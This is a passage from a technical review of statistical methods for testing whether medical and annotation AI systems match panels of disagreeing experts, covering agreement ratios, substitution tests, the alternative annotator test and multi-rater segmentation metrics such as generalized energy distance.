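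Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation*. After a stroke, doctors want to know how much brain tissue has died. On a plain CT scan, this tissue is only slightly darker than its surroundings, and experts disagree about where it ends. Three neuroradiologists outlined it in 232 patients. The team trained a program on the outlines of the most experienced, expert A, and kept 32 patients for testing. They then asked whether experts B and C agreed with the program about as well as they agreed with A. They didn't consider how well B and C agreed with each other, so the result compares the program only with A, not with the whole panel.

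They used seven measures for each of the two experts, 14 comparisons in all. For measures that run from 0 to 1, such as Dice, the margin was 0.2. For differences in volume it was 3 ml, and for distances 3 mm. The program was non-inferior in 11 comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests:

| Measure | B and A | B and program | C and A | C and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
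| Volumetric similarity | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Volume difference (ml) | 8.40 | 7.11* | 7.28 | 5.99 |
| Hausdorff distance, ignoring the worst 5% (mm) | 15.89 | 12.39* | 21.97 | 18.13* |

*Non-inferiority not shown.

In all three failures, the program's median was better than expert A's, but with 32 patients the results varied too much to rule out a shortfall larger than the margin. The same uncertainty would have favoured the program in a test for a difference. Ostmeier and colleagues still summarise the program as non-inferior to the experts, without limiting the claim to the measures on which it passed.

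The opposite happened with volumetric similarity, which compares the sizes of two outlines and ignores where they lie. Expert C scored 0.64 with A but only 0.51 with the program, and the program passed because the difference of 0.13 was within the margin. For Dice, a margin of 0.2 is very wide when C and A score only 0.25 with each other. A program that scored 0.06 with C, which means almost no overlap, would have been within it. The team based the margins on how much agreement varied among the experts. That variation averaged 0.19 for the measures from 0 to 1 and 2.53 for those in millilitres or millimetres. This method ties the margins to normal practice, but it doesn't show how large an error would have to be to harm a patient.

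The study also shows why the choice of experts matters. In the test patients, the median volume was 13 ml in A's outlines and 14 ml in B's, but only 2 ml in C's. The program's Dice score was 0.56 against B and 0.36 against C, a gap far larger than the 0.02 or 0.03 that separates many competing programs.

### From outlines to written diagnoses

The same comparison works for answers in words if we can decide whether two answers match. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, applied it to language models that diagnose patients from a written conversation. In half of the 360 dialogues they collected, two medical experts acted out a scripted case. In the other half, an actor played the patient and a language model played the doctor. Seven resident physicians and the models under test each read every dialogue and wrote three possible diagnoses for it.

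The team used two measures of agreement. Pairwise precision is the share of matches among all pairs made by taking one diagnosis from each list. Pairwise recall is the share of dialogues in which the two lists have at least one diagnosis in common. Relative precision and relative recall divide the AI's agreement with the physicians by the physicians' agreement with each other. In their basic form, both ratios are Williams indexes.

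The new element is a hardness parameter, H, which runs from 0 to 1:

relative score = [(1 − H) × best AI–expert agreement + H × mean AI–expert agreement] / [(1 − H) × worst expert–expert agreement + H × mean expert–expert agreement]

At hardness H = 1, the score is the ratio of the two averages. At H = 0, it compares the AI's best match with the two experts who agree least. In the three-expert example, with Dice as the measure of agreement, the score is 0.82 / 0.84 = 0.976 at H = 1 and 0.86 / 0.80 = 1.075 at H = 0, and the AI passes at any H below 0.75.

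A model scores above 1 at H = 0 if it agrees with at least one physician better than the two least similar physicians agree with each other. Kopanichuk and colleagues take such a score to mean that the model deserves a place among the experts because it is less of an outlier than the most deviant of them, but the condition is weaker than that. A larger panel makes it easier to meet, since there are more chances for the AI to match a physician well and for two physicians to match badly. Seven physicians form 21 pairs, and a single physician who disagrees with the others can make it easier for every model to score above 1.

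They scored eight language models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. At H = 1 the results were:

| Model | Relative precision, one diagnosis | Relative recall, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| GigaChat-Max | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-Large | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Qwen-72B | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
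| Dist-Qwen32B | 0.88 | 0.91 |

At H = 0, all eight models passed on precision, and only the last two failed on recall. The results also depended on how many diagnoses were compared. DeepSeek-R1's first diagnosis matched the physicians' less often than the physicians matched each other, but its list of three overlapped with their lists more often than those lists overlapped with each other. The team considers the differences between the top three models too small to be meaningful.

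The scores also depend on how the team decided whether two diagnoses match. They trained a program to do this, using labels from three medical experts. It was right for 98% of 1,469 test pairs, but most pairs don't match, so that figure overstates how well it identifies matches. It missed about a tenth of the true matches, and about 9% of the matches it reported were wrong. These errors affect the top and bottom of the ratio alike, unless the models phrase their diagnoses in a way that the program handles better or worse. GigaChat-Max, one of the eight models tested, also supplied one of the judgements the matching program relied on.

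In the scripted cases, the person playing the patient knew which disease they were acting out. The relative scores don't use this information. It would have been useful for checking whether the models that agreed best with the physicians also named the scripted disease most often.

### Why less scatter is enough to pass

Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that AI models can be more consistent than human experts, and Ronchetti and colleagues conclude that their program was more precise. But a score above 1 does not by itself show greater skill. The reason is easiest to see with squared distances, which Obuchowski and colleagues used for numerical readings.

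Suppose experts estimate the volume of a tumour, and their answers vary independently around a mean, μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The average squared difference between two experts is 2σ², because each has an error and the variances of independent errors add up. A machine that always answers μ differs from an expert only by that expert's error, so its average squared difference from the experts is σ², half the average between two experts.

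If the experts' answers have a mean of 10 ml and a standard deviation of 2 ml, the squared difference between two experts averages 8 ml². For a machine that answers 10 ml, the squared difference from an expert averages 4 ml². The machine passes this test easily, though it has only learned what a typical expert would say.

Diagnoses work in a similar way. Suppose that for every patient, 60% of physicians would give one diagnosis and 40% another. Two random physicians would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). A model that always gives the more common diagnosis would agree with a random physician 60% of the time, so its relative precision would be 0.60 / 0.52 = 1.15, the same as DeepSeek-V3's. A model could therefore get that score without any knowledge that the physicians lack, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 works this way.

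Giving the typical expert's answer can still be valuable. If the experts' errors scatter around the truth, their mean is more accurate than most of them individually, and so is an AI that reproduces it. But if the experts share a bias, the AI reproduces that too.

The second consequence is more worrying. Suppose the machine's answers are off by a fixed amount, b, and also have some scatter of their own, with a standard deviation of τ. The two averages are then:

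- Between two experts: σ² + σ² = 2σ²
- Between the machine and an expert: b² + τ² + σ²

The machine agrees with the experts at least as well as they agree with each other whenever b² + τ² is no greater than σ². A machine with no scatter can therefore be off by up to one standard deviation of the experts' answers, in the same direction, on every case. In the tumour example, it could answer 12 ml each time, and its average squared difference from the experts would be 2² + 4 = 8, the same as the experts' average squared difference from each other. If the experts' answers follow a normal curve, 12 ml is higher than 84% of them. The limit falls to 0.87 standard deviations for a machine with half the experts' scatter, and to zero for one with as much scatter as the experts.

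The comparison therefore allows a machine more bias if it has little random error, but the two kinds of error have different effects. Over 100 such patients, an expert's random errors would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total within about 20 ml of the panel's, while the machine's total would be 200 ml too high. That could matter a great deal in, for example, a drug trial that adds up tumour volumes.

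These exact figures apply only to squared distances, but Dice can behave similarly. In Hu and colleagues' simulation with circles, members of the panels with the largest shifts had a mean Dice score of 0.81 to 0.84 with each other. The paired devices, most of which had smaller shifts, scored 0.84 to 0.85 against the panel members.

The eye study may be a real case. The program's estimates of how far the choroid's boundary had moved varied less than the experts' and were on average 14% to 20% smaller at each of the three time intervals. The estimates varied so widely that this difference in averages could be chance, but the Williams index would not have penalised it. A rough calculation suggests that the comparison was lenient. An expert's repeated tracings of the same image had a standard deviation of about 25 micrometres. An estimate of movement needs two tracings, so if their errors were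 independent, each estimate had an error of about 35 micrometres and two experts would typically have differed by about 49. The experts' estimates averaged only 5.5 micrometres, with a standard deviation of 39. A program that always reported no movement would therefore have differed from the experts by about 40 micrometres, less than they differed from each other. The real program did better, since its estimates grew with the time between scans and it had detected artificial changes of 5 micrometres in earlier tests.

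An evaluator can catch this kind of bias by also reporting the signed difference between the AI and the panel's mean, such as how much larger or smaller its outlines are on average. Squared distance and the Dice score don't show whether the AI's answers are too large or too small. In the tumour example, the machine that always answers 12 ml does as well as the experts on squared distance. But with three experts and only 10 patients, its answers would average about 2 ml above the panel's mean, give or take 0.7 ml.

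## Could the AI take one expert's place on the panel?

Agreement ratios and SegAgree compare two averages without changing the panel. A substitution test replaces one expert with the AI and measures agreement within the panel again. If agreement falls by no more than a stated margin, the AI and the expert are interchangeable.

In the earlier example of three experts and an AI outlining one tumour, the experts' mean Dice score with each other was 0.84.

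| Expert replaced | Score of the remaining pair | AI's scores with that pair | New mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.86 and 0.78 | 0.840 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.82 and 0.78 | 0.813 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 and 0.86 | 0.827 | −0.013 |

The AI could replace A without reducing agreement, but not B or C. Whether it passes depends on whether the evaluator requires it to be able to replace one expert, most of them, all of them, or the average expert.

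The average change is −0.013, two-thirds of the 0.02 by which the AI's mean score fell short of the experts' own. Replacing one of n experts affects 2/n of the pairs, so the average change is always 2/n times that shortfall. Averaging over all the substitutions therefore measures the same shortfall on a smaller scale, and an AI with little scatter can still pass despite a bias. The same is approximately true for chance-corrected measures such as kappa. The individual substitutions add new information by showing which experts the AI could replace.

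### The statistical Turing test

Researchers who build seizure detectors for newborns call this a statistical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. Seizures in newborns often have no visible signs, so specialists look for them in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and mark where each one starts and stops. No independent test shows whose marks are right.

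Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*, used recordings from 51 newborns in Cork and 79 in Helsinki. Three experts had marked each set. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for the three experts.
2. Replace each expert in turn with the AI and recalculate kappa.
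3. Average the three changes.
4. Redraw the newborns at random 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for the average change.

The detector passed if the interval included zero. The team tried five sizes of model, and only the largest passed on both sets. These are the results for the three largest:

| Model | Change in kappa, Cork | Change in kappa, Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | −0.195 (−0.324 to −0.066) | −0.052 (−0.118 to 0.010)* |
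| Large | −0.114 (−0.221 to −0.008) | −0.066 (−0.126 to −0.001) |
| Extra large | −0.094 (−0.189 to 0.005)* | −0.082 (−0.156 to 0.002)* |

*Passed.

Hogan and colleagues treated the lack of a detectable difference as equivalence. On the Helsinki recordings, the extra-large model lowered agreement more than the large one, but it passed because its interval was slightly wider, while the large one failed.

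The same rule gave opposite verdicts on similar shortfalls for an older detector. Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues (2022), in *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, compared the detector's agreement with two experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In 18 newborns, its kappa fell short by 0.084 (0.003 to 0.226), and the team called it inferior. After they retrained it on more varied recordings, the shortfall was 0.077 (−0.002 to 0.232), and they called it non-inferior because the interval now just included zero.

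In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) replaced this rule with a margin based on the experts' own variation. They resample the recordings many times and calculate the experts' kappa each time. The margin is the distance from the mean of those values down to their 2.5th percentile. The AI passes if the 5th percentile of its average change in kappa is greater than the negative of the margin, so an uncertain result now counts against it.

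This is an improvement, but like the margins in the stroke study, this margin doesn't reflect harm to patients. It also shrinks as a study adds recordings, because it measures how precisely the study estimates the experts' kappa. The AI therefore has to meet a stricter standard in a larger study.

### Which version can tell experts from non-experts?

With real recordings, nobody knows which raters deserve to pass, so Kljajic and colleagues compared several versions of the test on simulated raters. They created 116 datasets of 30 raters each, of whom 1 to 29 were experts. A computer gave each moment of a recording a probability of seizure, which the experts followed with some random error. The non-experts consistently marked too much or too little in half the datasets, and made errors in no particular direction in the other half. Half the datasets also had equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure,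 while the rest had 25 times as much non-seizure as seizure.

Each rater in turn took the AI's place and was compared with the other 29. A test's score is the share of raters it classified correctly, passing experts and failing non-experts, with more weight on datasets that contain more experts. A test that passes everyone scores 0.656, because experts are the majority in the most heavily weighted datasets.

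| Test | What the AI has to do | Score across the four types of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | Stay within the margin on average over all substitutions | 0.964–0.993 |
| Average AC1 | The same, with another agreement measure | 0.802–0.993 |
| Majority of raters | Stay within the margin for most substitutions | 0.849–0.926 |
| AI against consensus, kappa | Agree with the majority vote about as well as the raters agree with each other | 0.842–0.884 |
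| All raters | Stay within the margin for every substitution | 0.731–0.817 |
| Pairwise comparison | Fall no further behind a rater than raters fall behind each other | 0.658–0.690 |
| Any rater | Stay within the margin for at least one substitution | 0.658–0.662 |

The average-kappa test consistently passed the experts and rejected more of the non-experts as the number of experts grew. The any-rater test gives each candidate 29 chances and requires only one success, so it passed almost everyone. The all-raters test rejected every non-expert, but it also rejected many experts.

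Gwet's AC1 was designed to avoid kappa's odd behaviour with rare conditions. It worked as well as kappa when seizures were common, but not when they were rare. When there was more than ten times as much non-seizure time as seizure time, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even if two sets of marks had no seizure moment in common. Seizures are rarer than that in practice, and the ratio in the Cork recordings is about 50 to 1.

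The high scores for average kappa come from favourable conditions. The panels had 29 members, while real panels often have three. The simulated experts made only random errors, and the non-experts were designed to be inaccurate, which made them easier to detect than a slightly less skilled qualified reader would be. The simulation also generated each moment independently, so it contained no realistic seizures with a beginning and an end.

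Kljajic and colleagues then tested a real detector, published in 2019, on the Helsinki recordings. Its accuracy was 94%, although it found only 73% of the seizure time. The 5th percentile of its average change in kappa was −0.176, well below the limit of −0.077. It failed the average-kappa, majority, all-raters and any-rater tests but passed the comparison with the consensus, so a developer who had run only that comparison could have claimed expert-level performance.

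The comparison with the consensus is lenient partly because a majority vote removes some of the experts' individual errors, so the vote is easier to agree with than a single expert. Suppose three experts are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, and their errors are independent. Each pair of experts then has a kappa of 0.64. Their majority vote is right 97% of the time, so an AI that is right only 84% of the time also has a kappa of 0.64 with that vote. The AI appears to match the experts, though it makes 60% more errors than each of them. If it replaced one of them, the panel's kappa would fall by about 0.065. The published rule is even more lenient, because the AI passes if its confidence interval merely overlaps the experts'.

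The any-rater test, which passed almost everyone in the simulation, rejected this detector. The three Helsinki experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.77, so probably none of them was easy to replace. The simulation's ranking of strict and lenient tests may therefore not hold for every panel.

Two of the four authors, John O'Toole and Robert Hogan, work for CergenX, which develops seizure detection for newborns. Both worked on the 2024 detector, and the test that came out best is a revised version of the one they used for it. But the revision doesn't seem to favour their product. The margin depends only on the experts' marks, so the limit of −0.077 should apply to any detector on the Helsinki recordings. The extra-large model's average change there was −0.082, so it would fail even without allowing for uncertainty.

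### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for language models that label text or images in place of people. The test leaves out one annotator and compares how closely the model and that person match the remaining annotators, rather than recalculating the whole panel's agreement.

1. For each item, measure how well the model matches the remaining annotators, and how well the person left out matches them. For categories, this is the share of matching labels. For numerical ratings it is based on distance, and for free text on similarity.
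2. Calculate ρ_AI, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_AI is greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the model succeeded. A rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

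The suggested allowance is 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers. Experts get the largest allowance because they are the most expensive. With this allowance, a model can pass even if it is usually further from the panel than the person it replaces.

Suppose that over 100 items the model is closer to the others on 22, the person is closer on 26, and they tie on 52. Ties count for both, so ρ_AI is 0.74 and ρ_person is 0.78. The model succeeds with an allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.012) but fails with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.2). Given enough items, a model could be closer than the person on only 10% of them and less close on 29%, and still succeed with an allowance of 0.2.

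The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for multiple tests by limiting the expected share of false successes to 5%. Whether a p-value counts as a success depends on the other p-values. With three annotators, three p-values of 0.012 all count, because the threshold is 0.027 when all three fall below it. If only one were 0.012 and the other two were large, it would not count, because the threshold would be 0.009.

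Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. Newer models have since overtaken all six, but the results show how much the verdict varies from task to task:

| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two associated words | 8 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support offered to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
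| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained workers | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained workers | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 trained workers | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
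| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd-workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

Results also varied within a task. On the skin lesions, every model that could read images passed when judging colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Showing a model four labelled examples often helped. Two models that had failed on summaries then passed, probably because the examples showed how the experts used the scale.

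Calderon and colleagues compare models by averaging ρ_AI over all the annotators. When one answer dominates, a model can do well on this measure by giving that answer regardless of the item. On the summaries, Mistral-v3 had the highest average, 0.62, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. For one aspect, whether a summary was consistent with its source, the experts had given the top score 89% of the time. Mistral also gave mostly top scores, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time. The team proposes giving more weight to items with rare labels.

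They also proved that the ideal model for this test always gives the annotators' majority label, or their mean rating on a numerical scale. Such a model would do at least as well as every annotator on every item, so this test, like the agreement ratios, rewards the panel's typical answer.

In most of the datasets, the best model needed fewer than 100 items to pass with an allowance of 0.2 and about 100 to 150 with 0.1. In simulations where the model was exactly as accurate as the annotators, it passed at 0.2 with fewer than 50 items but failed when the allowance was below 0.1. So failing with a small allowance doesn't show that the model is worse than a person.

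### An equivalence test built on Krippendorff's alpha

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, return to the panel's overall agreement, which they measure with Krippendorff's alpha. They compare alpha for a group of people with the average alpha when a language model replaces each person in turn. The model passes only if two one-sided tests rule out both a fall and a rise in alpha larger than the margin. A model that made the panel much more consistent would fail, because the aim is for it to be indistinguishable from a person, not merely as good as one.

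A second group of people labels the same items, and the margin is the difference between the two groups' alphas multiplied by a fraction that sets how strict the test is. This ties the margin to real human variation, but a single difference between two groups depends heavily on chance. If the groups had the same alpha, the margin would be zero and no substitute, human or AI, could pass.

The team tested GPT-4o mini on two public datasets. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5, they used two groups of 19 people and asked the model to answer as an average film-watcher. For PolitiFact, they used two groups of 43 crowd-workers who had rated the truthfulness of politicians' statements on a three-level scale. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels. The p-value shown is the larger of the two, which decides the result:

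| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, average of ten runs | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| p-value, model | 0.004 (pass) | 0.155 (fail) |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 (fail) | 0.092 (fail) |

He and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since rating films mostly requires knowledge of common tastes, while checking facts requires evidence and domain knowledge. On PolitiFact, the model also avoided the extreme labels, which people used more often.

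The figures don't support this explanation well. On PolitiFact, alpha was slightly higher with the model than without it, so on average the model did not disrupt the group. The model probably failed because this margin varied from run to run by almost as much as the margin itself. Random labels came closer to passing than the model did. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can check facts.

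The pass on MovieLens is also weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.004 suggests. To estimate how much alpha varies, the team redraws the items 300 times. The formula treats each redraw as a new observation, so more redraws can lower the p-value without any new data. On MovieLens, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of redraws rose from 50 to 500.

### Panel size, missing answers and the choice of experts

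Random labels did so little damage on PolitiFact partly because the group was large. The effect of one substitution is inversely proportional to the number of annotators, as He and colleagues show mathematically. Suppose pairs of experts have an average kappa of 0.8 and the AI's average kappa with them is only 0.5. Replacing one expert with the AI lowers the panel's average to 0.6 if there are three experts, but only to about 0.786 if there are 43. With a margin of 0.05, the AI would fail on the panel of three and pass on the panel of 43.

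A fixed margin therefore becomes more lenient as the panel grows. On PolitiFact, the margin averaged 0.034, four times the drop in alpha that random labels caused. An evaluator can avoid this by shrinking the margin for larger panels, or by comparing the AI directly with the person it replaces, as the alternative annotator test does.

More annotators still help in other ways. With only two, the test compares the AI and one annotator with the other, whose habits then decide the result. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three. In the seizure simulations, adding one extreme rater made the average-kappa test slightly more lenient and the majority test stricter.

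In large projects, experts rarely label every item. Fleiss' kappa needs a complete set of answers, but Krippendorff's alpha does not, and Kljajic et al. found the two gave equivalent results. They conclude that, of the tests they compared, only average kappa with alpha in place of Fleiss' kappa can handle missing answers without further changes. He et al. give the model only the items that the replaced person had labelled, so that it doesn't gain influence by labelling more. The alternative annotator test also allows people to label different items, but each person should label at least 30.

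The choice of experts can matter more than their number. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) studied a dangerous condition in which seizures continue or recur with little pause. Some of the authors work for Ceribell, which makes the AI they tested. Five specialists read 604 adult EEGs, and two more read 382 of them. When the team took the majority view of three of the five, the number of recordings with the condition ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three they chose.

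A majority of all the readers agreed on eight cases. One specialist identified only one of them. Another identified all eight but also flagged about 14% of the other recordings. If either specialist were on the panel, an AI that had to replace only one expert would have an easy test to pass.

The team also judged the AI and each specialist against the majority view of the other specialists, much as the alternative annotator test does. The AI's median sensitivity was 100%, compared with 60% for the specialists, but its median specificity was lower, at 93.5% compared with 98.7%. Each comparison included only three to eight cases, so the sensitivities are very uncertain. At these specificities, the AI would raise about 39 false alarms in 600 recordings without the condition, and a typical specialist about 8. A single measure of agreement would combine the extra cases found with the extra false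 alarms, although they have very different consequences for patients.

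## How is a model scored when it gives several answers?

The tests described so far score one answer per case. That answer can fall well within the expert spread and still leave out most of it. In the earlier example of physicians split 60 to 40 between two diagnoses, a model that always gives the more common one does well on agreement ratios, but a doctor who reads its output learns nothing about the other. If a model gives several answers, evaluators can also require the set to reproduce the spread, with each view appearing about as often as it does among experts. The distinction between falling within the spread and reproducing it would also matter for a model meant to represent a population's values.

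A model trained on one person's outlines rarely achieves this. The *PANTHER challenge report* (2026) found that models outlining pancreatic tumours in MRI scans often reproduced the style of the annotator they had learned from. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* reports a similar result for tumours of the upper throat. A network trained on one oncologist's outlines had a Dice score of 0.87 with that oncologist but only 0.73 to 0.77 with three colleagues.

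### Models that draw many outlines

*A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018) added a random element to the U-Net. For each image, the model estimates a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, draws one list at random and uses it to produce an outline. Drawing again gives another outline of the same image. During training, a second network takes both the image and an expert's outline and estimates which numbers would produce that outline. The model learns to predict those numbers from the image alone.

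Simpler ways to get varied outlines include training several networks or randomly switching off parts of one. *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) compared these methods with the probabilistic U-Net on lung nodules. The probabilistic U-Net came closest to the radiologists' spread, and the simpler methods were nearly as close. An ordinary U-Net could not reproduce the spread because it draws the same outline every time. Many newer models start from random noise and turn it into an outline step by step.

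### Generalized energy distance

The 2018 paper compared the model's outlines with the experts' using the generalized energy distance (GED), which has since become the standard measure. The distance between two outlines is 1 minus their IoU, and papers usually report the squared form:

GED = 2 × (mean distance between a model outline and an expert outline) − (mean distance between two model outlines) − (mean distance between two expert outlines)

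A lower score is better. The first term measures how far the model's outlines are from the experts' outlines. The second lowers the score when the model's outlines vary. The third measures how much the experts' outlines vary, which is the same for every model, and brings the score to zero when the model's distribution matches the experts'.

Suppose half of all experts would draw outline A and half outline B. Each covers 70 pixels and they share 40, so together they cover 100. Their IoU is 0.4, so their distance is 0.6. Two experts picked at random draw different outlines half the time, so their mean distance is 0.3.

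- A model that alternates between A and B: 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- A model that always draws A: 2 × 0.3 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.3
- A model that always draws everything in A or B: 2 × 0.3 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.3

The combined outline of 100 pixels is a compromise at a distance of 0.3 from both A and B. It gets the same score as A, although half the experts would draw A and none would draw the combined outline. GED alone therefore can't show whether a model has picked a position that some experts hold or one that none of them hold.

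Variety can also hide poor accuracy. A model that always draws the same misplaced outline, which overlaps neither A nor B, scores 2 − 0 − 0.3 = 1.7. If it draws a different misplaced outline each time, and these don't overlap each other, its score improves to about 0.7, though it is no more useful. *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019) criticised GED for this reason, and *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) notes that random noise is enough to produce high diversity.

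It therefore helps to report the three terms separately, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, did for two models on the throat tumours:

| Mean distance | ProSeg | D-Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Between model and expert | 0.348 | 0.365 |
| Between two model outlines | 0.183 | 0.221 |
| Between two experts | 0.295 | 0.295 |
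| GED | 0.218 | 0.213 |

ProSeg, their own model, drew outlines closer to the experts', while D-Persona's varied more, and the two advantages almost cancelled out. Both models varied less than the experts did. (The paper's text swaps the two figures for variety, but the totals add up only this way round. The figure for the experts follows from the others.)

### Matching scores and soft Dice

Three other measures make up for some of these weaknesses. A best-match score pairs each expert's outline with the closest model outline and averages how well the pairs match. It shows whether the model covers every expert's view, but it doesn't penalize bad outlines, so a model that draws A once, B once and 48 useless outlines gets a perfect score.

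One-to-one matching pairs each model outline with a different expert outline so that the total overlap is as high as possible. The 2019 paper repeats the outlines in both sets until they are equally large, so every useless outline is paired and counts toward the score. If evaluators leave spare outlines unpaired, useless ones can be left out of the score. Some radiologists see no nodule where others do, so both outlines in a pair can be empty. The IoU is then 0/0, and evaluators have to decide how to score the pair.

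Soft Dice compares a map of the model's probability for each pixel with a map of the share of experts who marked that pixel. The evaluator applies several thresholds to both maps, calculates a Dice score at each threshold and averages the scores.

The example shows how the measures differ. The matching scores here use IoU, and soft Dice uses cuts at 0.25 and 0.75:

| What the model draws | GED | Best match | One-to-one | Soft Dice |
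|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in turn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Always everything in A or B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| The shared area and the combined area in turn | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 |

None of the four measures clearly separates the real position from the compromise. The last model gets a perfect soft Dice score without ever drawing an expert's outline. It marks the shared pixels every time and the disputed ones half the time, as the experts do, and soft Dice compares only each pixel's probability of being marked, not which pixels are marked together.

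The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. The network in the 2026 throat-tumour paper was trained partly to reduce GED. With 50 outlines per image, its GED was 0.176, half the probabilistic U-Net's 0.353, but the one-to-one Dice score rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. The network's one-to-one score was also slightly higher than its best-match score, which is impossible if both follow the paper's definitions, so small differences in these scores deserve little weight.

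Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers can use different numbers of outlines per image and different selections of data. In *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report a GED on lung nodules of 0.206 for their model with 16 outlines per image and 0.162 with 100. They report 0.252 for the probabilistic U-Net with 100 outlines, while the throat-tumour paper reports 0.217 for it with 50 outlines on a different selection from the same collection.

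### Do the model's probabilities match the experts?

When a model is calibrated to a panel, the experts mark, for example, 70% of the pixels to which it gives a probability of 0.7. To measure calibration error, evaluators group pixels by probability and find the gap in each group between the mean probability and the share of pixels the experts marked. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

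With several experts there are two versions. The per-rater version calculates the error against each expert separately and averages the results. The pooled version first combines all the experts' marks. They can favour different models when experts have consistent habits. Suppose three of five experts always include the blurred rim of a tumour and two never do:

| Model's probability for the rim | Per-rater error | Pooled error |
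|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A probability of 0.6 matches the panel's split exactly, but an overconfident model scores better on the per-rater version. If the experts disagreed at random from pixel to pixel, each would mark about 60% of the rim, and the model that gives 0.6 would score best on both versions.

Riera-Marín, García López and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rater Calibrated Segmentation Models*, trained a network to predict how many members of the panel would mark each pixel, with a larger penalty the further its prediction was from the actual count. They compared it with seven other ways of training on several experts' outlines, including STAPLE:

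| Task | Experts | Pooled error, new method | Pooled error, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in colon tissue | 7 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Optic disc in the eye | 7 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Optic cup in the eye | 7 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| Lung damage after COVID-19 | 3 | 1.5% | 5.2% |

The network's score for telling object from background was within one percentage point of the best method's on every task. Its low errors are encouraging, but its final output doesn't directly estimate the share of experts who would mark a pixel. The output is the probability that at least half the panel would mark it, while the error compares that probability with the share who did. If exactly five of seven experts were certain to mark a pixel, the correct output would be 1, but the share would be 0.71.

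Volumes need a separate measure. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) usually compares a forecast distribution with one outcome. The CURVAS competition, described below, uses it to compare the distribution of the experts' volumes with one prediction from the model. The organisers fit a normal curve to the experts' volumes and add up the model's pixel probabilities to get its predicted volume. The score is the total squared gap between the curve's cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the prediction. If the experts' volumes average 10 ml with a standard deviation of 2 ml, a prediction of 10 ml scores 0.47 ml and one of 12 ml scores 1.2 ml. With a standard deviation of 0.5 ml, 12 ml would score 1.7 ml, so the same error scores worse when the experts agree closely.

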